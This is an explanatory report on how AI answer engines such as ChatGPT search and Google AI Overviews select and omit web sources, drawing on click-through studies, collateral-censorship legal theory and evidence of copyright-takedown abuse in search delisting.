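# AI answer engines as gatekeepers between users and the web

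## How answer engines work and what collateral censorship means

An answer engine is an online service that answers questions with text drawn from web pages, with or without links to those pages. The term covers chatbots that can search the web, such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, and the AI-written summaries that some search engines place above their ordinary results, the best known being Google's AI Overviews. *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom, treats the two together. Traditional search returns a ranked list of links, and the user chooses which to open. An answer engine makes most of that choice itself, and a reader who stops at the answer cannot tell which pages it left out.

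Answer engines have a large and growing audience. OpenAI counted 11.2 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the European Union in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. By August 2026 the declared figure was 159.1 million, as TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* reported, and the European Commission put ChatGPT under the strictest duties of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has a threshold of 45 million users for them. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the newest count, 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. Google still had about 90% of the overall search market in late 2025, by the estimate in Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search*.

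A page left out of an answer stays online, and anyone who has its address can open it. Whether the omission can still work like a denial of access depends on where and why pages are left out, and on what the company that runs the engine could lose by including them.

### One question, from crawl to answer

Google's guide for website owners uses the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Suppose a veterinarian has written a true and lawful blog post reporting that several dogs fell ill after their owners sprayed a named weedkiller. The post can still be dropped at every step before it reaches the person who asked.

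A crawler (a program that fetches web pages) has to visit the blog long before anyone asks the question. Site owners can tell crawlers what they may fetch through a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. Among OpenAI's crawlers, GPTBot gathers training material, OAI-SearchBot feeds ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's request calls for it. OpenAI warns that sites that opt out of OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though they can still appear as navigational links. A vet who blocks every OpenAI crawler just to keep the post out of training data therefore also keeps it out of those answers.

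According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the blog's host and its content delivery network (CDN) must also let the search crawler's traffic through. A CDN is a company whose servers sit between websites and their visitors to speed up and protect the sites. For AI Overviews, Google requires that the page be in its search index and eligible to appear with a snippet, and that the site be included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners.

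Next, the engine decides whether to search. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. If it does not search, the model answers from its training, and the vet's post has no chance of a link. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to three engines daily for ninety days, with web search switched on. ChatGPT gave no citation in 30.8% of its answers, Gemini in 15.6% and Perplexity in 95.8%. The study used the companies' programming interfaces and, for ChatGPT, a small model, so the consumer apps may well behave differently. An answer without links also does not prove that no search took place. On a search results page, a query that brings up no AI Overview is better for the vet, because the ordinary list of links remains.

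If the engine does search, it rarely uses the words the person typed. Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches at once. For the weedy lawn, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The vet's post is more likely to appear in the results for the second search than the first. ChatGPT also rewrites questions, and if the user has turned on its memory feature, it may use what it has stored about them. For example, it may search for vegan restaurants when a vegan in San Francisco asks for restaurants nearby.

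In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the traffic between ChatGPT's servers and the browser. They put 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, twenty times each, and smaller sets of questions to two other versions. In the two fully tested versions, no observed run searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, roughly two runs in three searched only in English, which puts pages in Chinese at a disadvantage before any ranking begins.

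Retrieval and ranking come next, and most of the thinning out happens between the pages a search returns and the few that the answer cites. The averages per answer from Jiang and colleagues are:

| ChatGPT version | Searches | Main pages retrieved | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
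| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 5.2 and 5.4 versions got fewer questions, and the last column also counts supporting pages attached to a chosen reference, which the user may not see separately. Still, GPT-5.4 Thinking ran eight times as many searches as GPT-5.5 Instant and retrieved three times as many pages, but ended with only about one more citation.

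The pool of candidate pages changes from one run to the next. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the candidate pages for a question appeared in only one of the twenty runs, and 7.7% appeared in fourteen or more. So if the vet's post is missing from a single answer, that is weak evidence of anything.

Retrieval still matters most in determining which pages are cited. When Chen and Koudas replayed their questions, ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while the properties of the pages explained 2.8%. The questions were all commercial. ChatGPT's search results rarely matched those of Google or Bing, so ranking well in traditional search does not guarantee that ChatGPT will retrieve a page.

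The engine picks passages from the retrieved pages, writes the text and attaches links, though the order of these steps varies. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes three arrangements. In inline attribution, which Perplexity and ChatGPT's search mode use, the model adds citation markers as it writes and may overlook a relevant page. In pre-hoc attribution, which Claude's search mode uses, the system first selects passages and writes only from those, so anything it does not select cannot appear in the answer. In post-hoc attribution, the engine writes the text first, and a separate module then looks for sources that support it.

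An answer engine can link to a page without conveying what it says, so *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separately measures how often an engine selects a page and how much the page appears to influence the answer. This gap appeared in interviews for *Search Engines in the AI Era* (2025), in which Venkit, Laban and colleagues had 21 expert users compare YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity with Google. Nineteen said that answers on debatable topics lacked a rounded view. One remarked that an answer seemed to conform to the question even though the cited sources covered both the negatives and the positives. The sample is small and the engines are old versions by now, but the same failure is possible with the lawn question, where the vet's post could appear among the links under a paragraph that recommends the weedkiller.

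Finally, a company can apply policy filters to the question before any search or to the draft answer before the user sees it. A filter may lead to a refusal, which is an open failure to answer, whether through an error, a preset message or a polite decline. It may also lead to a silent omission, which is an answer that leaves out a relevant fact or source without saying so. If a company had a rule against repeating unproven allegations about named products, the person with the weeds might get a paragraph on lawn care that doesn't mention dogs.

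### Three causes of omission

The reader sees the same paragraph whatever removed the post. The cause matters all the same, because it decides who could put things right.

One possible cause is a legal demand from a court, an authority or a person with a legal claim, telling the company to remove something. OpenAI has a portal where governments submit removal requests and a web form where EU users can report illegal content, which can lead to removal or restriction.

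A company may also drop material as a precaution, because carrying it looks risky, even though nobody with the power to insist has demanded its removal. The imagined rule about product allegations is an example.

The rest is by-product of design. English-only searches for Chinese questions, a cap on how many pages fit in an answer and plain chance in retrieval all lose pages without anyone having had those pages in mind. (A publisher who deliberately blocks the crawler has made the choice personally, which is a different matter again.)

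These categories overlap. A company that obeys every complaint without checking it is acting both on legal demands and out of precaution. Precaution and by-product are also hard to tell apart from outside, and a single answer is not enough to distinguish them. If the vet's post appeared in some of twenty runs but not others, chance would be the natural explanation. If it never appeared for questions that named the weedkiller but appeared regularly when the name was removed, a filter would become more likely, though a change in the rewritten searches could produce the same pattern.

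### Where the idea of collateral censorship comes from

Lawyers developed the theory of collateral censorship well before answer engines existed. The term goes back to Meyerson's *Authors, Editors, and Uncommon Carriers* (1995), which defined it as "the silencing by a private party of the communication of others". Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) narrowed this to cases where the state targets A to control the speech of B. A is typically a company that runs part of the internet's infrastructure, and B is one of its many users. When A is told to block speakers like B or face punishment, it errs on the side of caution and removes lawful speech along with the unlawful.

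In this report, collateral censorship is an intermediary's suppression of other people's lawful speech to protect itself from liability or pressure. Overblocking is the loss of lawful or unrelated material when something else is the target, whatever the motive. The two often coincide, as they do in Balkin's account, but either can occur alone. A network that blocks a pirate site by its IP address is overblocking if it also takes down unrelated sites that share the address. When a search company removes an accurate but unflattering review because the reviewed business threatened to sue, that is collateral censorship but not overblocking, since the review was the target and nothing else was removed.

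American courts met the problem early, in the Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Kenneth Zeran sued the internet provider AOL for being slow to remove defamatory messages posted by an unidentified third party, refusing to post retractions and failing to screen for similar messages afterwards. AOL relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for what others post. Zeran argued that a provider should lose this protection once it had notice of the message. The court disagreed, reasoning that if notice created liability, providers would be liable only for publishing a message, never for removing one, and so would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", whether or not they were defamatory.

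Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, argues that the special harm of intermediary liability is that intermediaries will suppress speech that the author, facing the same law, would have published. Liability deters authors too, so deterrence alone doesn't distinguish intermediaries. But authors gain from speaking, through reputation, revenge or the satisfaction of warning others, and little of that benefit reaches the company that carries the message. Authors also have better access to the evidence. The vet has the clinic's records, whereas a search company has only a blog post. Wu quotes Meyerson's conclusion that even a slight threat of litigation is enough to deter a distributor from carrying what strangers have written.

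Scholars disagree about whether intermediaries need immunity. Some of those Wu discusses expect lost customers and bad publicity to restrain excessive blocking, and others accept some lost speech in exchange for removing harmful material. Mulligan (2013) argues in *Technological Intermediaries and Freedom of the Press* that governments can silence authors by threatening the intermediaries that carry their work, unless those intermediaries have near-complete immunity.

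The theory also has a limit that matters for answer engines. Balkin sees no special problem where A has a traditional publishing relationship with B, because the law assumes that a newspaper or book publisher has an interest in defending what it prints. Wu would treat anyone in the position of an original speaker as one, so a blogger who repeats a rumour counts as a speaker even if the rumour started elsewhere. An answer engine that restates the vet's claim in its own sentences looks much like that blogger, but its operator has no more attachment to the claim than a message board operator would. If courts treated the answer engine's operator as the speaker, it would be liable as an author but have as little reason as a distributor to defend the claim. Its incentive to drop the claim would then be stronger than in the cases the theory was built for.

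### The incentive to remove

Wu's argument fits in one inequality. Let p be the probability that an item is illegal, L the cost to the intermediary if it is, and b what the intermediary itself gains by carrying it. A company that looks only to its own account removes the item when

p × L > b, or equivalently when p > b / L.

With L = 10,000 and b = 10, the threshold is 10 / 10,000, or 0.1%, so anything more likely than that to be illegal is removed.

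The intermediary's calculation leaves out what a post is worth to its author and readers. Suppose a company gains 10 from carrying a post and faces a liability of 10,000 if the post is illegal. If each of 1,000 posts has a 0.2% chance of being illegal, the expected liability on each is 20, so the company removes them all, although on average 998 are lawful. If readers valued each post at 50, they would lose about 50,000 so that the company could avoid an expected liability of 20,000. An author who gained 200 from publishing and faced the same liability would publish at any risk up to 2%. Collateral censorship occurs when the risk is between 0.1% and 2%, because the author would publish the post but the intermediary would drop it.

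The simple version leaves out two further reasons to remove posts. First, defending against a meritless claim costs money. If one post in a hundred draws a legal threat that costs 2,000 to deal with, the expected cost is 20 per post, and with b = 10 the company does better to remove even posts it knows to be lawful. Second, a complaint raises the estimate of p but not b, so anyone who dislikes a post can make removal the better choice for the company by objecting. Wu cites a study by Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter in which more than thirty percent of copyright removal notices raised substantive questions about the underlying claim.

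Immunity reduces the other term, L. If L falls to zero and lawsuits fail quickly, there is no longer a legal reason to remove anything, only commercial ones.

The size of b is therefore decisive, and there is reason to think it is close to zero for a single source in an AI answer. This is an inference from how the engines work, not from any company's accounts. Wu notes that websites funded by advertising depend on user content in general for their revenue, but hardly at all on any one item. The effect should be stronger in an AI answer. GPT-5.5 Instant has about two dozen pages at hand and cites six or seven, so the vet's post adds only the difference between an answer that uses it and one that uses the next page in line. Readers never see the pool, and because it changes with every run, one missing page would be unremarkable even if they did. If b is 0.01 rather than 10, with L as before,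 the threshold falls to one in a million, and hardly any allegation against a named company carries so little risk.

Several things raise b. A page with no substitute is worth more, so the vet's post matters far more to someone who asks whether that weedkiller is safe for dogs than to someone who asks about weeds. Losses also add up, because an engine that dropped every page with an awkward claim would soon have little to offer on product safety. This is why Wu says that intermediaries can censor without losing revenue only "within limits". Competition raises b too, because a user who gets poor answers can try another service. *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising* (2025), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, finds that AI answers are bringing competition into a search market that Google has dominated.

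Competition only discourages problems that users notice, though. Refusals annoy users, and a company that refuses too often may lose them to a rival that answers. When an answer silently leaves something out, users don't notice and so aren't annoyed. Competition may therefore reduce refusals while doing little about missing sources. It could even make matters worse for the vet, if the easiest way to refuse less is to answer the question and leave out the risky part.

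## How often users go past the answer to the source

When an AI answer leaves out a page, users who scroll on to the ordinary search results may still find it. Most of the good evidence on how many people do so is about Google's AI Overviews, because the summary sits above a list of links and researchers can count the clicks on them.

### Browsing records from March 2025

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on a month of browsing records from 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They also ended their browsing session more often after pages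 with a summary (26% against 16%), although Pew counted any exit from the browser of five seconds or more as an ending. After about two-thirds of all searches, people moved elsewhere on Google or left without clicking a result.

The gap between 8% and 15% is a correlation, because Google doesn't show summaries at random. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced a summary, compared with only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "when is Easter" wants a date and may click nothing, with or without a summary, while someone who types the name of a bank wants the bank's website. If summaries appear mostly on the first kind of search, pages with summaries will get fewer clicks even if the summaries don't change anyone's behaviour. Pew also didn't see the pages its panellists saw. It relied on a scraping service that repeated the searches in April,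 so some visits probably ended up in the wrong group.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data with a regression that controlled for the length and form of each query and for the fact that some panellists click far more than others. Pages with a summary still had roughly half the odds of a click on a result. The regression also showed a problem with the raw comparison, because even on pages without a summary, people who typed a question were more likely to end the session than people who typed something else. Controlling for the form of a query does not separate easy questions, such as "how tall is Everest", from hard ones, such as "how do I contest a will", so the paper makes no causal claim.

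### An experiment that hid the summaries

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University randomly assigned which participants saw Google's AI summaries. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those who used Google as their main search engine and desktop Chrome as their only browser. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches, scrolling and clicks for two weeks in early 2026.

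Google stayed as it was for 396 participants. For another 374, an extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query.

The paper was revised in June, and the trade publication PPC Land reported the new figures. An overview appeared, or would have appeared, on about 41% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.37 clicks per search to outside websites, 39.8% fewer than the 0.62 made by people who didn't see it. The share of searches with no outside click was 73% with the overview and 54% without.

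The overview probably caused the difference. On searches that triggered no overview, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups clicked about equally often. After two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the groups, and the difference in clicking reversed. Hiding overviews didn't change how often people searched or how often they clicked on advertisements.

The effect of overviews on clicks depends almost entirely on their position on the page. Overviews lower down made no difference. When the overview was at the top, the first ordinary result got about 12 clicks per hundred searches, compared with 23 when the extension hid the overview. Results in fourth place or lower each got at most about three clicks per hundred searches, whether the overview was shown or hidden.

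In the closing survey, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, whether or not they had seen overviews. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries divert traffic without a measurable improvement for users. That holds for remembered impressions, but a questionnaire filled in two weeks later could easily miss small savings of time, as Agarwal conceded to the podcast host Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. The survey could detect a large change, since people in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. But satisfaction is a poor test for omissions, because someone who reads a paragraph about lawn care that doesn't mention dogs has no reason to rate it low.

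The participants were also paid volunteers on desktop computers, so the size of the effect may differ on phones, where the overview takes up more of the screen, or among people who spend less time online.

### Wikipedia before and after the launch

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the same effect from the publisher's side. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until after 2024. Because about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, the researchers compared monthly visits from search engines to some 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French, from December 2023 to December 2024.

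Search traffic to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones. The estimated loss is about 100 million visits a month.

The 5% and 40% figures are compatible because they are shares of different things. Agarwal and Sen counted only searches that showed an overview. The Wikipedia figure covers visits from all search engines and countries, and most of those visits involved no overview. If the whole decline came from American readers, their visits would have fallen by about 13% (5.14 divided by 0.4). The actual American figure is probably lower, since Google extended overviews to other countries during the second half of 2024.

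The method assumes that English, German and French traffic would have kept moving in step without the launch. A test with a false launch date of March 2024 found no effect, which supports this assumption. The conclusion still holds if traffic departed from the common trend by up to 40% of the largest change seen before the launch for German, and 35% for French. These margins are fairly modest, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

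Wikipedia lost these visits even though it is among the sources that AI summaries cite most often. A page can lose visitors because the answer conveyed its contents well, so falling traffic isn't in itself a sign that AI answers leave a source out.

### Google's reply

Google disputes that its summaries are depriving websites of visitors. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (August 2025) that the total number of ordinary clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year and that slightly more of them were "quality clicks", after which the user doesn't quickly go back. Reid argued that people who want to know the date of the next full moon may stop at the answer, but people with larger questions go on to read. By April 2026 Reid was saying that AI Overviews mostly cut "bounce" clicks, where someone opens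 a page, takes a fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. In July Nick Fox, another senior executive, said that the AI features alone now sent billions of clicks to websites every week but, as PPC Land noted, didn't say out of how many searches.

The claim that AI overviews absorb mainly worthless visits failed the one independent test it has had. If it were true, the extra clicks that appeared when Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews should have been worse than the rest. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that, with or without overviews, about four in ten clicks led back to the results page and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. Time spent on the sites did not differ measurably either.

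The claim about volume is harder to dismiss. Radsch (2026), a critic of Google who directs a media research centre at the Open Markets Institute, writes in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the experiment "dismantles the main defense" the company has offered. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because total clicks equal searches multiplied by clicks per search, and two weeks without overviews reveal little about whether years with them lead people to search more. In Agarwal and Sen's first draft, people made 0.52 outside clicks per search across all searches with overviews on, and 0.64 with overviews off. If everyone behaved like those participants, Google would need about 23% more searches to send out as many visitors as it would without overviews. Searches could have grown that much, but Google hasn't published the numbers that would show it.

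Outside evidence gives Google some support. Reid said that traffic was moving towards forums and first-hand accounts, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues that found more comments and more active commenters on Reddit after people began to see AI Overviews. In *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, Southern (2026) reports that a single website that opted out of these features estimated that they had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google.

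A search can succeed without the user opening any result, which search companies call "good abandonment." *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes one ranking change that improved click figures but lowered the predicted rate of good abandonment, and another that did the reverse. Search engineers therefore have reason not to measure success by clicks alone.

An AI answer placed above search results doesn't necessarily narrow what people read, at least on a newspaper's own site. The Washington Post randomly gave some readers who used its site search an AI answer that cited up to five articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), an analysis of 37,561 of those readers, reports that the feature made their collective attention more diverse. However, the Post was choosing among its own articles and gained from every click. Google doesn't have the same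 stake in whether users open the sites it cites.

### Few readers check

Opening a cited link is the most direct way to check an answer, but hardly anyone does it. Agarwal and Sen found that citations receive about 8% of clicks on searches with an overview, or three clicks per hundred searches. Pew found that people clicked a cited link in 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%, so citations received about one click in nine, a share similar to Agarwal and Sen's. Some people will have checked the answer against an ordinary result instead, so the total rate of checking may be higher than three in a hundred.

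People don't need much trust in AI to stop at its answer. Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information at about 3.4 out of 5, and those with higher trust did not react significantly differently to the overviews. Comfort with AI tools mattered more. Hiding the overview added about 0.28 clicks per search among people who were comfortable with such tools and 0.15 among the others. The effect was also stronger in people over 37. Convenience seems to explain these results better than trust does. If so, warnings that AI answers can be wrong may not send many more people to the sources.

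People who look closely at the answers see gaps, as the experts Venkit and colleagues interviewed did. But those experts were reading the answers specifically to judge them.

### Whether a missing page is a denied page

Users can still reach a page that an AI answer omits. Anyone with the address of the vet's post can open it, Google's ordinary results may list it just below the overview, and a rival engine may cite it, especially since ChatGPT's search results seldom match Google's. Calling the omission "de facto access control" is therefore false if taken literally, because a block would stop even a reader who knows exactly which page they want.

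The experiment's revised results support this. Hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per search when people were looking for information, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero when they were trying to reach a particular site. There were fewer searches for particular sites, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but people seem to reach the site they want whether or not the overview appears.

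Users who don't know a page exists can't go straight to its address, so they have to find it in the ordinary list of search results. Out of a hundred searches with an AI overview, 27 lead to an outside website, and without the overview 46 would, so the overview prevents a visit in about 19. In the other 54, users would have opened nothing anyway, although some might have read a headline in the list, which click counts don't capture.

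How many readers the vet loses depends on where the post ranked. In first place, it would still get about half its usual visitors. In sixth place, it got perhaps one or two visitors per hundred searches to begin with, so nearly everyone using traditional search already missed it. For a low-ranked page, then, the omission matters little compared with the old list of links, but it matters a great deal compared with an answer that included the warning, because everyone who read that answer would have learned about the dogs.

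Rival engines help only people who suspect that something is missing. In both main groups, more than 95% of participants said they had noticed no change in their search pages or weren't sure, even though the extension had removed every AI Overview from one group's pages for two weeks. If people don't notice when a whole feature disappears from the top of the page, hardly any will turn to a competitor over one missing source. The participants whom the extension pushed into AI Mode could see the change, so some of them installed other extensions to get the plain list of links back.

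All these figures are averages, and none of the researchers varied what an answer left out. Someone whose dog is already sick will probably search again, using words more likely to bring up the post. The comparison with a block is strongest when someone asks a general question, gets a plausible answer and has no reason to suspect a danger.

Users click through to outside sites even less often from a chatbot, which has no ordinary list of results under its answer. Participants using AI Mode made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the group using standard Google. Many of the people assigned to AI Mode had dropped out by then, so the comparison is rough. Those who stayed had to leave AI Mode to see the full list of results.

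## Search delisting and the lawful pages lost to it

Ordinary search results include some of what an AI answer leaves out, but they are incomplete too, because Google and Bing remove links at the request of copyright owners, private individuals, courts and governments. The pages stay online, but most searchers never learn that the links are missing. Search engines have removed links this way for more than twenty years and, unlike answer engines, have left records of it. Google builds its AI Overviews from the same index, so a delisted page may be missing from those answers too.

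### Copyright notices, step by step

Nearly all delisting happens under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law. A link to a pirated film does not usually infringe copyright in itself, but American courts have accepted that a company can sometimes be liable for linking. Section 512 of the act therefore protects search engines from damages as long as they promptly remove a link when the copyright owner sends a proper notice. Google follows the same procedure for copyright owners in every country.

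Someone who sells the weedkiller could easily target the vet's post about it. They could copy the text to a new website, backdate the copy and fill in Google's web form, claiming that the copy is the original and the vet's post infringes it. The sender has to state a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use, but the threat of perjury covers only the claim to represent the copyright owner. Someone who files under the name of an invented company has little to fear from it.

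Google says its teams then check each notice for completeness and other problems, and delist the page if they find none. It puts the average processing time at about six hours. Google may refuse if it cannot find the material, if the use looks fair (American law permits some copying for purposes such as comment and parody), or if the sender seems to be misusing the process. In one such case, a British driving school tried to remove a competitor's homepage because both sites had the same alphabetical list of towns.

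Google can't be reading most notices closely. Waugh (2026) cites research in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* suggesting that 100 reviewers at Google handle more than a million requests a day. A reviewer working an eight-hour shift would then have about three seconds for each request. In *A DMCA “Bot War”*, TorrentFreak considers it likely that an algorithm approves removals unless something is clearly wrong.

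The vet may not find out about the delisting. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) points out that the law doesn't require search engines to tell the page's owner. Google notifies owners who have registered with Search Console. It also sends copies of notices to Lumen, a public archive that began at Harvard in 2002, and links to the archived notice in place of the missing result where it legally can. Bing puts a note at the bottom of the results page. Searchers who scroll that far can see that something is gone, but they can't tell when an AI answer silently omits a page.

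A vet who does find out can send a counter-notice. According to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022), the accuser needs only a good-faith belief, while the person objecting risks a perjury conviction, so most people accept the removal. Waugh reports that after a counter-notice, the company must wait 10 to 14 business days before restoring the page, to give the accuser time to sue. Southern (2026) warns in *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google* that a complaint can remove a live page before anyone has resolved the dispute. Companies and copyright owners told Urban and colleagues that people rarely used counter-notices, and the researchers found no sign of any in the notices they sampled.

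Section 512(f) penalizes senders who misrepresent their claims, but EFF (2020), the American digital rights group, argued that this has not curbed abuse. Harvard Law School's *Shine on* points out that the companies that receive notices also have little reason to question them.

### Forged originals and real articles

People have used the back-dating trick many times. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes how someone copied an article critical of a PR firm to a fake website and then told Google that the real article was the copy. According to Waugh, several people did the same in 2023 to reports about Russia by the British news site Byline Times. Shreya Tewari, a researcher on the Lumen project, found nearly 34,000 notices in the archive that appeared to be attempts to misuse the system.

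Tewari counted suspicious notices, not lost pages. Lumen has only the information in each notice, so a researcher can spot a familiar pattern but often can't confirm who sent the notice. A notice in the archive also doesn't prove that the page it targeted was removed.

Individual cases are firmer evidence because the publisher knows who wrote the article and can see when it disappears from search. In June 2026, someone using the name DRF Corporation told Google that a story in Press Gazette, the trade magazine Waugh writes for, was copied from a Reddit post. The story criticised Clickout Media, a casino marketing company, and the Reddit post was about something else entirely. Google delisted the story at once and restored it after a few days. It was the second time Google had delisted one of the magazine's reports on the company because of a copyright notice. Google did not notify Press Gazette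 either time, and the magazine learned of the removals from search marketing professionals following the story. The same sender had filed more than 10,000 requests, though nobody has shown how many were false.

Losing even a few days in search results matters a great deal for a news story, since most of its readers come early. A gambling industry executive told Waugh that most people don't know how to reverse a false notice and can spend weeks or months trying, while an attacker can file against the same page again at almost no cost. On Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, dozens of profiles offer takedown services for as little as €20 per request.

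Governments have used the same tool. Media outlets in Nicaragua received copyright complaints for publishing speeches by the president, Daniel Ortega, and later had the videos restored. The campaign group Access Now reports similar tactics in Ecuador and Tanzania. Radsch, the critic of Google quoted earlier on AI Overviews, cites research suggesting that bogus notices have targeted a third of journalists who work in the global south or in exile. Waugh's article gives that figure at third hand, and it covers other platforms as well as search.

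Google replied that the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a record of valid notices. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Senders named about five billion links in 2025, and even if only 1% came from senders without such a record, that would be 50 million links.

### How often the notices are wrong

The best measurement is more than a decade old. Urban and colleagues at Berkeley and Columbia drew a random sample of 1,826 from the roughly 108 million requests that reached Lumen between May and October 2013. They and a team of law students then compared, where possible, the work named in each request with the page targeted for removal. Almost all the requests concerned Google's web search, and 95.4% came from members of Google's programme for trusted high-volume senders.

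In 4.2% of the requests, the reported page clearly did not match the copyrighted work. At that rate, the whole set would contain roughly 4.5 million mistaken requests over six months. The British record industry's trade association, acting for the singer Usher, reported a copy of the film *The House of Usher*. A company working for HBO reported an episode of *New Girl* as a copy of the series *Girls*.

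A larger group, 28.4% of requests, raised doubts about their validity. The most common problem, in 15.4% of all requests, was failing to meet the law's basic requirements, usually because the notice pointed to a page of search results rather than a particular file. Signs of fair use, such as a remix or a cover version, appeared in 7.3%. Another 2.3% seemed to concern something other than copyright infringement, such as a trademark.

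None of these numbers measures how many lawful pages were lost. The *New Girl* file was probably also pirated, but from a different owner, and a vague notice may still point to real piracy. The fair-use group comes closest to lawful material, but Urban and colleagues lacked the information to settle those cases and say that their merit will vary. A post on a University of Akron blog called the study overblown and its data incomplete, and complained that headlines repeated the claim that nearly 30% of requests were questionable. The complaint is fair if readers take "questionable" to mean "wrong", but Urban and colleagues don't use the word that way. Their method also probably missed errors, because in 26% of cases the material was already gone when they looked, and they assumed those notices were valid unless something suggested otherwise.

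Mistaken requests usually succeeded. By its own count, Google removed 97.5% of reported links in that period. Even if every request it refused had been mismatched, about 1.7% of all requests, or some 1.8 million in six months, would have been both mistaken and successful. This is a rough estimate, because the removal rate and the error rate come from different sets of notices.

The sample provides very little evidence about posts like the vet's, because over two-thirds of the requests targeted sites for sharing or finding files. Personal websites and blogs made up 0.3% (about five requests) and news sites 0.1% (about two). A separate sample from Google's image search is more informative, because those notices mostly targeted social media, personal sites and blogs, and mostly came from individuals and small businesses. Of its 1,732 requests, 70.2% raised serious questions. One person sent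 more than half of the sample, all on improper grounds, but the share among the other senders was still 36.8%. The error rate therefore seems to be higher for notices that target ordinary people's pages, though there are far fewer of them.

### Twenty-one billion links

The volume of reported links has grown greatly since 2013. The counter on Google's public report has stood at 17.9 billion since May 2026, but Van der Sar, in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, downloaded the underlying data and found that senders had reported 21.3 billion links by 28 November. Google removed 2.18 billion of the 3.4 billion links added since May, and another 1.14 billion were not in its index.

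When Google receives a notice against a page outside its index, it blocks the page in advance so that it won't appear if a crawler finds it later. Such pages made up about 35% of the links reported in 2025, according to TorrentFreak. By November 2026 they made up 54%, largely because of Aylo, which owns Pornhub. This second way for a page to disappear is hard to notice because the page had no traffic to lose.

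The totals count a link again each time someone reports it, as Google's *Content removals due to copyright visible changes* explains, so the number of distinct pages is smaller. The error rates from 2013 also can't be applied to these totals, because the senders have changed. The largest sender in 2025 was Link-Busters, which works for book publishers and reported 3.2 billion links. TorrentFreak considers its record good, as it sticks to a narrow set of piracy sites. There is no evidence for the 210 million errors a year that 4.2% of five billion would give.

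According to TorrentFreak's *Rightsholders Asked Google to Remove Six Billion ‘Pirate’ Links*, senders had reported six billion links across about four million domains by 2022, and 400 of those domains accounted for 41% of everything Google had removed. The reported domains also included the White House, the FBI and the New York Times. Google typically catches errors like these when the site has a certain audience and reputation, which a vet's blog lacks.

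Notices can also hurt pages that nobody reported. Google uses the number of valid notices against a site as one signal in ranking it, so a site with many notices may rank lower. One copyright owner told Urban and colleagues that whether pirate sites left the first page through demotion or delisting was "an academic debate". Agarwal and Sen's click data support that view, since results below the top few got hardly any clicks. Lawful pages on a demoted site lose visitors too, but no transparency report includes that loss.

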